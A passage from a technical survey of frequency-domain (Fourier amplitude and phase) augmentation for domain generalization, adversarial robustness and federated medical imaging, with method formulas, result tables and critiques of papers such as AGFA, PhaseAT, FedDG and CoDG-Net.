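The loss comes from a result in domain adaptation theory. A classifier's error on a new domain is limited if all the classifiers that do well on the source domain also agree with each other on the new one. AGFA therefore looks for images on which good classifiers disagree. Instead of training many classifiers, it keeps a probability distribution over the weights of the last layer, so the score for class $k$ has a mean $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_k$. For an image of class $y$, the loss is

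$$\max\Big(0,\;1+\max_{k\neq y}(\mu_k+1.96\,\sigma_k)-(\mu_y-1.96\,\sigma_y)\Big).$$

The loss compares a pessimistic score for the correct class with the highest optimistic score among the other classes. Suppose the correct class has mean 5 and standard deviation 1, and its only rival has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. The pessimistic score is 3.04 and the optimistic one is 2.98. The correct class leads by only 0.06, and the required margin is 1, so the loss is 0.94.

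On the five DomainBed datasets, AGFA averaged 68.0%, against 66.8% for random amplitude mix with SWAD, the weight-averaging method. The gain was between 0.7 and 1.3 points on every dataset. AGFA also uses SWAD, and experiments on PACS show how much it depends on that:

| Version of AGFA | Average accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|
| Complete | 89.30 |
| Loss that ignores the labels | 87.95 |
| Generated pixels, loss that ignores the labels | 87.95 |
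| Generated amplitudes not mixed with the originals | 87.25 |
| Without SWAD | 84.97 |

Without SWAD, AGFA was only 0.3 points ahead of random amplitude mix (84.7) and behind FACT (86.4). SWAD alone, with no generator, scored 88.1, higher than three of the four reduced versions. Kim, Li and Hospedales conclude that generating amplitudes is better than generating whole images, but the second and third rows show that the two score the same when both use the loss without labels. Generating amplitudes seems to help because it lets the trainer keep the source image's label, which a freely generated image does not have.

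*DAT* argues that a random donor is usually either so different that it damages the picture or so similar that it changes too little, and instead adds a generator to adversarial training. The generator has four linear layers and receives random numbers and the classifier's output for the image, so it can produce different amplitudes for different images. After mixing these with the original amplitudes, the method computes small adversarial pixel changes for both the original and the mixed image. This would double the computation needed for the attack, but with a modified attack loss, five steps are enough. The paper reports average gains in robustness to attacks of about 2.1 points on CIFAR-10, 2.2 on CIFAR-100 and 2.3 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

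### Finding the frequencies a network relies on

A network can identify a class from a few frequencies that happen to distinguish it in the training set, without recognising the object. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024) calls this a frequency shortcut and tries to disrupt it with two kinds of altered image.

Adversarial Amplitude Uncertainty Augmentation (AAUA) changes the low frequencies. It picks a window of random size, up to half the image's height and width, and computes the mean μ and spread σ of the amplitudes inside it for each colour channel. It also measures how much these two statistics vary between the images in the batch, which gives $\Sigma_\mu$ and $\Sigma_\sigma$. The new amplitudes are

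$$A'=\mu'+\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}(A-\mu),\qquad \mu'=\mu+d_\mu\Sigma_\mu,\qquad \sigma'=\sigma+d_\sigma\Sigma_\sigma.$$

The optimizer adjusts only $d_\mu$ and $d_\sigma$, which together hold six numbers for a colour image. In each of five steps, it moves each number by 1 in the direction that raises the loss. Tying the changes to the variation within the batch keeps them somewhat realistic, but five steps can shift a statistic by five standard deviations.

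The formula can also produce negative amplitudes. In a window with a mean of 100, doubling the spread turns an amplitude of 20 into $100+2(20-100)=-60$. A negative amplitude inverts its wave, so AAUA preserves phase only if the program prevents negative amplitudes.

Adversarial Amplitude Dropout (AAD) removes frequencies altogether. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every amplitude and rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. It then uses them as probabilities of setting each amplitude to zero. (The rescaling formula in the paper subtracts the maximum where it should subtract the minimum. Taken literally, it would never remove anything.)

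Removing an amplitude also removes the phase information at that frequency. The row [0, 4, 0, 0] from the four-pixel example becomes [0, 2, 0, 2] when frequencies 1 and 3 are removed. The remaining waves keep their phases, but the result no longer shows whether the bright pixel was the second or the fourth. AAD can therefore delete evidence of shape along with the shortcuts.

He and colleagues trained on one domain at a time and tested on others:

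| Training | Digits | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.29 | 46.09 |
| FACT | – | 59.10 |
| AugMix | 72.45 | 62.47 |
| SADA | 76.56 | 65.71 |
| AAUA and AAD | 81.39 | 67.91 |
| FFM, another frequency-based method | 73.45 | 70.4 |

AAUA and AAD together beat FACT by 8.8 points on PACS, though FACT is at a disadvantage with one source domain because all its donors share that domain's style. AAUA contributes more than AAD. With a consistency penalty, AAUA scored 66.47 on PACS and AAD scored 63.91. The combined method beat SADA by 2.2 points on PACS and 1 point on CIFAR-10-C, and it doesn't need the computationally intensive map. But each AAUA image takes five extra forward and backward passes through the network, and FFM scored higher on PACS.

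In a separate test, He and colleagues measured the shortcuts directly by filtering images from ten ImageNet classes to keep only the frequencies that dominate a network's decision for each class. The filtering badly damaged the objects, so a network that still recognises the class is probably using a shortcut. On average, an ordinary ResNet-18 correctly recognised 28.6% of the filtered images, compared with 27.4% with FACT and 21.2% with AAUA and AAD together. Used alone, AAUA and AAD each roughly doubled the rate at which the network assigned a class to filtered images of other classes. He and colleagues suggest that disturbing only the low frequencies makes the network rely on shortcuts in the high ones.

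### Letting gradients set the mix

D-GAP, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, keeps the donor image of ordinary amplitude mix but gives each frequency its own weight. It is a domain adaptation method, so the donor is an unlabelled image from the target domain. At each frequency in a square region, it takes the size $G$ of the gradient of the loss with respect to the source image's amplitude, and computes

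$$D=\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{G-\bar{G}}{s_G}\right),\qquad A_{\text{mix}}=(1-D)\,\mathcal{A}(x)+D\,\mathcal{A}(x'),$$

where $\bar{G}$ and $s_G$ are the mean and standard deviation of $G$. A frequency of average sensitivity gets an equal mix of the two images. One that is a standard deviation more sensitive takes 73% of its amplitude from the donor. D-GAP also sets lower and upper limits on $D$. It then blends in some of the donor's pixels to restore detail that the amplitude change has blurred, which brings back a little of the donor's phase.

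D-GAP uses the gradient to set how far each amplitude moves, but takes the direction from the donor. It therefore does not search for the worst amplitudes, and the change may lower the loss.

The table shows scores on new domains for four datasets. BirdCalls contains birdsong recordings, and Galaxy10 contains telescope images of galaxies. The scores are F1 for iWildCam and BirdCalls and accuracy for the other two.

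| Training | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | BirdCalls | Galaxy10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 31.2 | 91.4 | 30.1 | 54.3 |
| Gradient-guided amplitudes, no pixel blending | 35.6 | 95.7 | 37.6 | 77.9 |
| Fixed low-frequency mask instead of gradients | 36.0 | 96.1 | 38.4 | 80.5 |
| Complete D-GAP | 36.8 | 96.4 | 40.7 | 83.4 |

The complete method beat FACT by 2.1 points on iWildCam and 5.6 on BirdCalls. But FACT does not use target images, so these gaps overstate what the gradients add. The fixed mask is a better comparison because it replaces the gradients with a rule that doesn't depend on the network, and it scores only 0.3 to 2.9 points lower. On newer architectures, D-GAP beat semantic-aware mixup on PACS by 3.4 points with ConvNeXt and 1.0 with a ViT.

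A training step took 90 milliseconds, more than three times as long as in ordinary training and about 1.4 times as long as with FACT. It used no more memory than ordinary training.

High sensitivity may not be a flaw, since a network should be sensitive to frequencies that hold real evidence. Wang, Wang and colleagues measured how much the top 10% most sensitive frequencies overlap between images. On Galaxy10, the overlap was 0.555 for images from the same domain but different classes, and 0.545 for images of the same class from different domains. They hoped the first figure would be higher, and it was, but the difference is tiny. On Office-Home the difference was a little larger, 0.304 against 0.277.

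The gradient also measures the effect of changing an amplitude by one unit, which is a negligible share of a strong low-frequency amplitude but a large share of a weak high-frequency one. SADA's map accounts for this by scaling each test wave to the average amplitude. D-GAP and AAD use the raw gradient, so they may underestimate how much a network depends on low frequencies.

### Attacking bands of frequencies

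*RDA* (Huang, Guan and colleagues, 2021) uses an attack to keep a network from overfitting during domain adaptation. The attack, called Fourier adversarial attacking, splits the spectrum into 192 rings around the zero frequency. A small learned gate selects at most about a tenth of the rings, and the attack mixes each one with the same ring of a random target image.

The attack is limited in which rings it can change, but the changes within them can be as large as the difference between two photographs. A third network is trained to reconstruct the original image from the rings that the gate leaves unchanged. The gate is penalized for reconstruction errors, so it learns to choose rings that contribute little to the image. The attack mixes complex values, so it changes the phase in the chosen rings as well as the amplitude.

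Training updates either the attacker or the network while the other stays fixed, depending on the entropy of the network's predictions. The attacker learns to raise the loss when the predictions are very confident, and the network learns when they are uncertain.

In adaptation from GTA5 to Cityscapes, attacking only the loss on labelled game frames raised a source-only network from 36.6 to 45.2 mIoU. Yang and Soatto's random low-frequency swap alone had reached 44.64 with the same network design, so most of this gain may come from showing the network some of the target's appearance, which needs no search. Adding the attack to Yang and Soatto's full method raised mIoU from 50.5 to 52.8, which is clearer evidence that the attack itself helps.

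Huang and colleagues also added it to a method that trains on pseudo-labels, which raised mIoU by 7.5 points, from 42.6 to 50.1. Six other remedies for overfitting, including mixup and ordinary adversarial examples, gained at most 1.7 points. The comparison does not isolate the value of the attack, because none of the six brings in parts of target images and no version picks the rings at random. The extra networks add computation during training but not when the finished model is used.

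### Amplitudes from adversarial examples

An ordinary adversarial example also has an amplitude spectrum, and a trainer can borrow that instead of searching for one. Tan, Kawamoto and Kera (2022), in *Adversarial amplitude swap towards robust image classifiers*, compute an adversarial version $x_{adv}$ of a clean image $x$ and exchange the two spectra. Their Equations 6 and 7 define an adversarial amplitude image and an adversarial phase image:

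$$x_{AA}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{A}(x_{adv})\,e^{j\mathcal{P}(x)}\big),\qquad x_{AP}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{A}(x)\,e^{j\mathcal{P}(x_{adv})}\big).$$

(The sentence before the equations lists the two pairs in the wrong order, but the equations match the names.) Tan and colleagues (2023) prefer the amplitudes of an adversarial image to those of a random image because an adversarial image contains changes that already lead the network to a wrong answer. They argue that training on its amplitudes should therefore push the network more strongly to rely on phase.

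The four-pixel example shows what the exchange does. Suppose an attacker brightens the first pixel of [0, 4, 0, 0] by 1, giving [1, 4, 0, 0]. To two decimals, the recombined rows are

$$x_{AA}=[0.50,\;4.06,\;0.50,\;-0.06],\qquad x_{AP}=[0.49,\;3.94,\;-0.49,\;0.06].$$

Each row contains about half of the attack. The amplitude half brightens both neighbours of the bright pixel equally, while the phase half brightens one and darkens the other, so only the phase half shows which side the attacker changed.

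Tan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that changes every pixel value by the same amount in a single step. They then tested it with PGD, which takes 20 steps. Both attacks could change each value by up to 8 on a scale of 255. The table also includes the combined version of Amplitude-Phase Recombination (APR), Chen and colleagues' method of swapping whole spectra. Corruption accuracy is the average over the five severities.

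| Training images | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.8 | 86.5 | 65.6 | 0.0 |
| APR | 94.6 | 89.8 | 66.2 | 0.3 |
| Clean and adversarial | 93.3 | 87.9 | 87.4 | 3.4 |
| Clean and adversarial amplitude | 92.8 | 88.5 | 78.5 | 30.6 |
| Clean and adversarial phase | 89.1 | 86.3 | 69.8 | 33.5 |

Training with adversarial amplitudes gave 30.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 0.3% for recombination alone and 3.4% for standard adversarial training. Its accuracy on corrupted images was 88.5%, between the results for the other two methods. So on this network, the same kind of training image helped against both attacks and corruptions.

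Other networks give a different picture. The next table compares accuracy under PGD for three networks and two training attacks.

| Network | Attack used in training | Adversarial images | Adversarial amplitude | Adversarial phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | FGSM | 3.4 | 30.6 | 33.5 |
| WideResNet | FGSM | 45.7 | 28.7 | 38.4 |
| DenseNet | FGSM | 31.6 | 22.1 | 25.4 |
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 53.9 | 47.9 | 44.0 |
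| WideResNet | PGD | 46.2 | 42.6 | 39.6 |
| DenseNet | PGD | 37.3 | 28.9 | 30.2 |

Standard adversarial training did better in five of the six cases. On WideResNet with FGSM, it reached 45.7%, compared with 28.7% for adversarial amplitudes. The swap offers a compromise in these cases. With adversarial amplitudes, the same WideResNet classified 91.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 86.1% for standard adversarial training. Its corruption accuracy was also higher, at 86.4% compared with 83.3%.

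On Tiny ImageNet, the benefit of adversarial amplitudes nearly disappeared. Corruption accuracy was 34.3%, the same as with APR and only 0.2 points above ordinary training, and accuracy under PGD was 0.5%.

The robustness figures may also be too high. Tan and colleagues used a step size of 0.1 in the test attack. If that is on the same scale as the limit of about 0.03, each step reaches the edge of the permitted range, so the attack searches only coarsely. They did not test these networks with a stronger set of attacks such as AutoAttack.

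### Catastrophic overfitting

The 3.4% in the first row results from catastrophic overfitting, a known failure of training with FGSM. The network becomes very good at resisting this single-step attack but loses almost all resistance to others.

FGSM computes the gradient of the loss once, at the clean image, and moves as far as the limit allows in the direction of the gradient's signs. This is the most harmful change only if the loss rises roughly in a straight line over that distance. A network can lower its training loss by becoming robust, or by bending the loss surface so that the gradient at the clean image points in a harmless direction. In the second case, the single step lands on an easy image even though harder ones are nearby. PGD can find those harder images because it recomputes the gradient after every step.

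ResNet-18 had 87.4% accuracy under FGSM but only 3.4% under PGD. A WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100 was more accurate under FGSM (70.1%) than on clean images (63.7%), but its accuracy was only 1.3% under PGD. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its changes, so the network had probably learned to infer the label from the pattern of those changes.

Replacing the phase removes about half of the FGSM pattern, so a network cannot do well on the recombined images just by learning to recognise or deflect that pattern. With adversarial amplitudes, the same WideResNet kept 8.9% accuracy under PGD. That is still low, but the improvement fits this explanation. Tan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the more moderate changes in their images. In a direct test, they trained a WideResNet only on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy under PGD was 19.1% with the full FGSM images and 40.4% with adversarial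 amplitudes.

Training with PGD suffers from a slower failure called robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack stops improving or falls late in training, when the learning rate drops. Adversarial amplitudes prevented this only when combined with clean images.

The swap also made very strong attacks usable for training. Tan and colleagues let PGD change each pixel by up to half of the full range, after which people could barely recognise the objects. Restoring the clean phase made them easier to recognise. A WideResNet trained on clean and recombined images reached a corruption accuracy of 86.2%, compared with 71.0% when the attack images were left unaltered. The training gave little protection against attackers, though, with an accuracy of only 2.1% under an ordinary PGD attack.

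### Where an attack does its damage

If networks rely mostly on phase to recognise images, an attack should cause most of its errors by changing the phase. Tan and colleagues tested this on networks trained only on clean images, using test images that combined the amplitude of a clean image with the phase of its attacked version, or the reverse. ResNet-18 misclassified 5.2% of clean images and 99.9% of images attacked with PGD. Its error was 37.8% when only the amplitude came from the attacked image and 76.4% when only the phase did. WideResNet and DenseNet gave similar results. With the weaker FGSM attack, ResNet-18's error was only slightly higher for attacked phase (27.0%) than for attacked amplitude (22.6%).

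*DAT* reports the same order for PGD and three other attacks. The size of the perturbation alone does not explain this, because a perturbation unrelated to the image, such as random noise, disturbs amplitude and phase about equally. A well-optimised attack evidently does more of its harm through the phase. This may be because, as in the four-pixel example, a change to the amplitudes alone can only spread symmetrically around what is already in the picture, while a change to the phase can push an edge to one side.

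High-frequency amplitudes are much smaller than low-frequency ones, so *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) compares the disturbance at different frequencies by expressing the amplitude differences between clean and attacked images as percentages.

Which attack does more harm also depends on training. After adversarial training, the ResNet-18 in *DAT* was more accurate on images with attacked phase than on those with attacked amplitude, the reverse of the ordinary network. Adding random amplitudes to adversarial training further improved its accuracy on images with attacked phase but barely changed its accuracy on those with attacked amplitude. These results support the idea that varying the amplitudes makes a network use phase more reliably, and they count against the view that phase is always the weak point.

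The adversarial amplitude swap restores the clean phase and so discards the more harmful part of each attack. With FGSM, training on adversarial phase images gave higher accuracy under PGD on all three networks, but lower accuracy on clean and corrupted images.

### Attacking the phase instead

*PhaseAT* turns the usual rule around. It keeps the amplitudes of medical images and searches for harmful changes to the phase, with the aim of making classifiers work in new hospitals. It changes only the brightness channel of an image, so the colours stay the same. In five steps, it adds to each phase a shift $\delta(u,v)$ that raises the loss, subject to a maximum size for the shift. A mask $W$, which runs from 0 to 1, gives larger steps to the frequencies where the loss responds most:

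$$\delta\;\leftarrow\;\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta+\eta\,W\,\mathrm{sign}(G_\delta)\big),$$

where η is the step size and $G_\delta$ is the gradient with respect to the phase. The network trains on the original and altered images with equal weight.

On Camelyon17, with one of the five hospitals held out at a time, average accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.7%. A method that draws amplitudes at random scored 81.6%. When the network trained on a single hospital, the largest gain was from 52.1% to 74.3%. On retinal photographs from four sources, in which the network grades damage caused by diabetes, ordinary training scored 51.8%, random amplitudes 56.8% and *PhaseAT* 58.1%.

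These networks started from random weights. A network pretrained on ImageNet already scored 90.7% on Camelyon17. *PhaseAT* raised this by only one point, and it lowered the score on one hospital from 92.6% to 86.9%.

The paper also compares variants of the method on Camelyon17:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.9 |
| Search over amplitude, phase fixed | 77.9 |
| Search over both | 78.5 |
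| Random phase shifts, amplitude fixed | 81.9 |
| *PhaseAT* | 85.7 |
| *PhaseAT* without the mask | 56.5 |

The amplitude search gained nothing here, but the test was unfair to it because hospitals stain their slides in different colours, and a search restricted to the brightness channel cannot vary the colour. The other amplitude method in the comparison gained several points on the same data. Random phase shifts recovered about half of the full gain, so much of the benefit comes from varying the phase at all rather than from finding the worst shifts.

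The success of *PhaseAT* shows that a small enough change of phase can leave the label correct. A shift of 0.5 radians moves a wave 20 pixels long by about 1.6 pixels, which would seldom alter a diagnosis. People tolerate much larger shifts. Wichmann and colleagues found that viewers still recognised animals after random shifts of up to 90°. Limiting the phase shifts can therefore protect the label, as keeping the phase fixed does. Without the mask, accuracy fell 21 points below that of ordinary training, which shows that the limits matter.

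*PhaseAT* is harder to reconcile with the usual explanation of why amplitude augmentation works. Xu and colleagues' argument for amplitude mix implies that varying one part of an image penalises features that depend on it. Varying the amplitudes should therefore make a network rely on phase, and varying the phase should do the opposite. Yet the paper presents *PhaseAT* as a way to strengthen the network's use of anatomical structure, which it attributes to the phase. Perhaps the network learns to use shape features that survive small displacements. Or both kinds of augmentation may work mainly because they supply difficult images whose labels are still correct.

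The case for keeping phase unchanged is stronger in segmentation, because moving an edge makes the labels of nearby pixels wrong. *PhaseAT* covers only classification. A limited phase change can still be harmless in segmentation, since the attack by Huang and colleagues alters the phase in up to a tenth of the frequency rings and improves mIoU.

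## Amplitudes from shared stores, random draws and filters

An amplitude swap needs a donor image that looks different from the training image, and many teams do not have one. All their images may come from one video game or one clinic, or suitable donor images may be in other hospitals that cannot share scans. Some methods share amplitude spectra instead of scans. Others mix amplitudes at random within a single domain, generate new ones from noise, or weaken the image's own low frequencies with a filter.

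### A store shared between hospitals

Federated learning lets several hospitals train one network without pooling their images. In the basic procedure, federated averaging (FedAvg), each hospital trains a copy of the network on its own scans and sends the weights to a central server. The server averages the weights, counting hospitals with more images more heavily, and sends the result back for another round. Each copy trains on images from only one hospital's equipment, which is a drawback for domain generalization.

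Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FedDG*, have the hospitals share amplitude spectra as well as weights:

1. Each hospital computes the amplitude spectrum of every training image and puts it in a store that all the hospitals can read.
2. For each local image, a hospital draws one spectrum at random from each of the other hospitals.
3. Inside a low-frequency window, it averages the local and borrowed amplitudes, giving the borrowed ones a random weight λ between 0 and 1.
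4. It combines the result with the local phase, applies the inverse DFT and keeps the local labels.

FedDG therefore combines the window of Yang and Soatto's swap with the random weight of amplitude mix. It also changes how the network learns from the altered copies $t$ of an image $x$. The hospital first takes a trial step of size $s$ on the original image, then measures the loss of the updated network on the altered copies:

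$$\hat\theta=\theta-s\,\nabla L(x;\theta),\qquad \min_\theta\;\Big[L(x;\theta)+L_{\text{meta}}(t;\hat\theta)\Big].$$

This favours weights for which training on one hospital's images also helps on images with another hospital's amplitudes. The second loss includes a term that separates the network's features along an organ's edge from those just outside it.

Liu and colleagues tested FedDG on two segmentation tasks, holding out one hospital or data source at a time. The first was to outline the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the cup, the hollow in the middle of the disc, in retinal photographs from four centres. The second was to outline the prostate in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans from six sources. The table gives average Dice scores as percentages. The Dice score is twice the area of overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas.

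| Training | Retinal photographs | Prostate MRI |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 85.01 | 85.57 |
| JiGen, which adds jigsaw puzzles as a second task | 86.06 | 86.26 |
| FedDG | 87.03 | 87.39 |

FedDG beat FedAvg at every held-out site. In an ablation on the optic disc, setting λ to 0 removed only the amplitude step. Every fixed λ above 0 scored higher than this, and drawing λ from the full range scored highest, but all these settings were within about 1.5 points of each other.

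### What a shared spectrum reveals

Liu and colleagues argue that the store protects patients' privacy because the phase never leaves the hospital and nobody can rebuild an image from its amplitude alone. Their experiments don't test this claim, and it is not true in general.

An image of $N$ pixels has only about $N/2$ independent amplitudes, too few to determine the picture if every pixel is unknown. But an attacker may know that part of the frame is black, like the area around the head in a brain scan. Suppose a row of four pixels has amplitudes 4, 3.16, 2 and 3.16, and the attacker knows that the last two pixels are black. The first amplitude is the sum of the first two pixels and the third is their difference, so the pixels are 3 and 1. The attacker cannot tell [3, 1, 0, 0] from [1, 3, 0, 0], but a reversed scan still shows the patient's anatomy. Fienup's 1978 method uses constraints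 of this kind to recover whole images.

The images in FedDG are harder to recover than a brain scan would be, because they probably have little black border. The researchers cropped the retinal photographs to the area around the optic disc and gave the prostate scans a similar field of view.

An attacker could also train a network to reconstruct the images. *Parametric Feature Transfer* (2024) demonstrates this for another kind of shared data, the features that a pretrained network extracts from an image. The attacker trains a generative model on pairs of features and images from a similar dataset, then applies it to the features a client shares. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructed images closely resembled the private ones. Amplitude spectra might resist this attack better than those features do, but that would need to be tested.

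Checking whether the store includes a particular patient's scan is even easier. The store has a separate spectrum for every image, grouped by hospital, so anyone who already has a copy of the scan, prepared in the same way, can compute its spectrum and look for a match. A match would show that the hospital holds that patient's scan.

Hospitals could avoid much of this risk by sharing fewer amplitudes. At 384×384 pixels, the window in FedDG covers only 7×7 entries, or 49 of the 147,456 in each colour channel. The method never uses the other borrowed amplitudes, so sharing only these 49 would produce exactly the same training images. Reconstruction would be far harder, although someone might still be able to match the amplitudes to a known scan.

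*Federated Domain Generalization for Image Recognition via Cross-Client Style Transfer* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method designed to share less information. Each hospital sends 1,024 numbers, the means and standard deviations of 512 feature maps from a pretrained network, either for single images or for its whole collection. These numbers don't record positions within the image, and the researchers largely failed when they tried to rebuild images from them with a generative network. A style-transfer network then uses the numbers to restyle local images. Unlike an amplitude swap, it regenerates the whole image and may move edges, which matters less in image recognition, the paper's task, than in segmentation.

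### A running store for training with few labels

*SemAlign* uses a store of amplitude spectra because labels are scarce. Its training data covers several domains and includes many unlabelled images, but only five or ten labelled images per class. During training, the store is continually updated with the spectra of earlier images, which are swapped at random into later ones. The store offers more donors than a batch, which contains only 32 images, and it doesn't require a record of which domain each image came from.

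For an unlabelled image, the network predicts a pseudo-label from a lightly altered copy, then trains on a heavily altered copy whose amplitudes may have been swapped. The swap therefore cannot distort the pseudo-label, but it can damage the heavily altered copy so much that the label no longer fits.

With ten labels per class, *SemAlign* averaged 64.6% over four benchmarks, compared with 62.0% for the best earlier method. No ablation isolates the swap, because the 1.2-point gain on PACS comes from adding swaps, phase-only images and a texture-smoothing filter together. The alterations are fairly quick to compute. A pass through the data took 60 seconds, compared with 39 for the method *SemAlign* builds on and 98 for one that uses style transfer.

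### Mixing within one domain

*FOUND* trains an object detector on 19,395 street photographs taken on clear days and tests it at night, in rain and in fog. It starts from CLIP the Gap, a detector that uses written descriptions of the weather to vary the network's features, and adds two components, only one of which involves a Fourier transform.

The first is amplitude mix, applied to each training image with a probability of one half. The donors are other clear-day photographs. The second is a penalty on the network's features, based on the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is like a bell curve for directions. If $z$ is the feature vector of a detected object, scaled to length 1, its density for class $k$ is

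$$p(z)=C(\kappa_k)\,e^{\kappa_k\,\mu_k^\top z},$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average direction for the class, $\kappa_k$ measures how tightly the features cluster around it, and $C$ is a normalising constant. The penalty is $-\log p(z)$, so it pulls cars towards other cars and people towards other people, whatever the weather.

The paper's ablation reports mean average precision, a detection score that is higher when a model finds more objects with fewer false alarms. The last column averages the four new conditions.

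| Training | Clear day | Clear night | Rain at dusk | Rain at night | Fog | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 51.3 | 36.9 | 32.3 | 18.7 | 38.5 | 31.6 |
| Mix on every image | 51.7 | 35.9 | 34.4 | 20.0 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| Mix on every image, with penalty | 52.2 | 36.0 | 33.4 | 18.3 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Mix on half of the images, with penalty | 53.5 | 39.1 | 35.4 | 20.8 | 38.9 | 33.6 |

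Mixing every image improved results in rain but lowered them by 5.3 points in fog. Adding the penalty recovered 2 points in fog and lost about as much in rain. The ablation therefore shows that mixing every image is harmful on average. The final 2-point gain came when the researchers mixed only half of the images, but they did not test that setting without the penalty, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from occasional mixing.

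The paper attributes the drop in performance in fog to a collapse of the network's features under strong augmentation. A simpler explanation would be that the network hardly ever saw an unaltered photograph. Its slightly higher score on clear days counts against both as general explanations. FACT avoids constant mixing by training on the original images alongside the altered ones.

### Generating amplitudes from noise

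Amplitudes from one domain resemble each other, so Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoDG-Net*, generate new ones with a diffusion model. Such a model learns to remove noise in many small steps, after which it can turn pure noise into new data. Here the data are amplitude spectra $A$. During training, the program adds Gaussian noise ε to them:

$$A_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,A+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

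where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 towards 0 as the step number $t$ rises. A network learns to predict the noise from $A_t$, the step number and the image's phase. To alter a scan, the program starts from noise, removes it step by step under the guidance of the scan's phase, and combines the resulting amplitudes with that phase.

The guidance makes sense because edges need waves of the right strength as well as the right alignment, as Rhodes and colleagues found with human viewers. An amplitude spectrum generated for a particular phase could therefore suit the picture better than one from a random donor. But Song and colleagues did not test the model without the guidance.

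Before the diffusion step, they alter the scans with random curves that replace each brightness value with another. They tested both steps on brain tumours in four types of MRI scan, including T2, T1 and T1CE (T1 with a contrast agent), training on one type and testing on the other three. The table gives average Dice scores on the types not used in training.

| Training | Trained on T2 | Trained on T1CE |
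|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 29.69 | 40.85 |
| FedDG | 30.37 | 31.72 |
| Generated amplitudes only | 33.35 | 44.13 |
| Brightness curves only | 51.82 | 44.30 |
| Both | 67.59 | 61.71 |
| Both, with the complete CoDG-Net | 72.62 | 72.15 |

This ablation does isolate the effect of the generated amplitudes. They add a little over 3 points alone, but 16 and 17 points when added to the brightness curves. Song and colleagues explain that a diffusion model trained on one type of scan produces only amplitudes typical of that type, and that the curves give it a wider range to learn from.

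A further reason may be that fluid is bright in a T2 scan and dark in a T1 scan, and reversing an image's contrast changes its phase. If 4 is the brightest value, reversing the row [0, 4, 0, 0] gives [4, 0, 4, 4], which shifts every wave except the constant by 180°. Changing the amplitudes while keeping the phase cannot do this, but a downward-sloping brightness curve can. This would also explain why FedDG, with only one type of scan to borrow from, scored just 5.82 on T1 after training on T2, compared with 5.02 without augmentation. *Federated Learning for Cross-Modality Medical Image Segmentation via Augmentation-Driven Generalization* (2026) also describes existing methods, including FedDG, as limited when different hospitals hold different kinds of scan.

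Augmentation lowered the score on the original type of scan. A network trained and tested on T2 scored 84.52 without augmentation and 79.33 with both steps. The complete CoDG-Net recovers this loss with a second branch that learns to turn altered scans back into the originals and shares selected features with the segmentation branch. It scored 85.29 on T2.

Its lead over earlier methods is smaller than the paper implies. For networks trained on T2, Song and colleagues list an average of 68.11 for the best competitor, MixStyleFlow, but MixStyleFlow's three scores average 70.25, which reduces the lead from 4.5 points to 2.4. On retinal photographs from several sources, the lead over the best competitor was only about 0.4 points.

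### Weakening the low frequencies

A filter needs neither donors nor a generator. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RaffeSDG*, multiply each entry of the spectrum by

$$\eta(u,v)=\frac{1}{1+\left[D_0/D(u,v)\right]^{2n}},$$

where $D$ is the distance from the zero frequency. This is a Butterworth filter. It halves the amplitude at distance $D_0$, leaves much higher frequencies almost unchanged and removes the zero-frequency term completely. The order $n$ sets how sharply it cuts off. Since η is never negative, the filter changes no phases except at the zero frequency, where nothing is left. Each colour channel gets its own random $D_0$ and $n$, so the balance of colours changes too. The method then blends two filtered versions of an image, with one fading into the other across the frame.

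Li and colleagues trained a U-Net, a standard medical segmentation network, to trace blood vessels in a set of 40 retinal photographs, and tested it on four other datasets. In their ablation, they added one step at a time.

| Augmentation | Average Dice |
|---|---|
| None beyond rotation and similar changes | 0.491 |
| Filter with an abrupt cut-off | 0.416 |
| Butterworth filter, same for all channels | 0.548 |
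| Butterworth filter, separate for each channel | 0.631 |
| Separate filters and blending | 0.676 |

This is a clear test of the amplitude step. Separate filters add 0.14, and blending adds another 0.045. Much of the gain comes from one dataset, where the separate filters raised the score from 0.219 to 0.583. The abrupt filter made results worse because it leaves ripples around edges, and a ripple beside a vessel can look like another vessel.

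This method suits vessels because they are thin lines, which depend mostly on the high frequencies that the filter keeps. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it suits greyscale scans less well, because these scans have no colour balance to vary. The complete method still scored highest on ultrasound images of cartilage (0.802 against 0.780 for the next best) and, narrowly, on scans of retinal layers (0.753 against 0.748).

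Saito and Hotta adapted the filter to street scenes. They argue that amplitude mix has little to offer when all the images come from one domain, because the camera and lighting stay the same. They also object to separate filters for each channel, since grass and pavement have similar shapes and differ mainly in colour. Their mask is

$$M(u,v)=1-\frac{\alpha}{1+\left[D(u,v)/\beta\right]^{2n}},$$

with a random α between 0 and 1 that is the same for all channels. At the zero frequency, the mask equals $1-\alpha$, so it darkens the picture without removing its colour. They draw β from values up to 0.4, a limit they chose with their domain independence measure. If β is a share of the image's size, a circle of radius 0.4 contains half of the spectrum.

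They added the filter to Rein, a method for fine-tuning large pretrained networks, with DINOv2 as the network. The table gives mIoU after training on GTA5 and testing on three sets of real street scenes.

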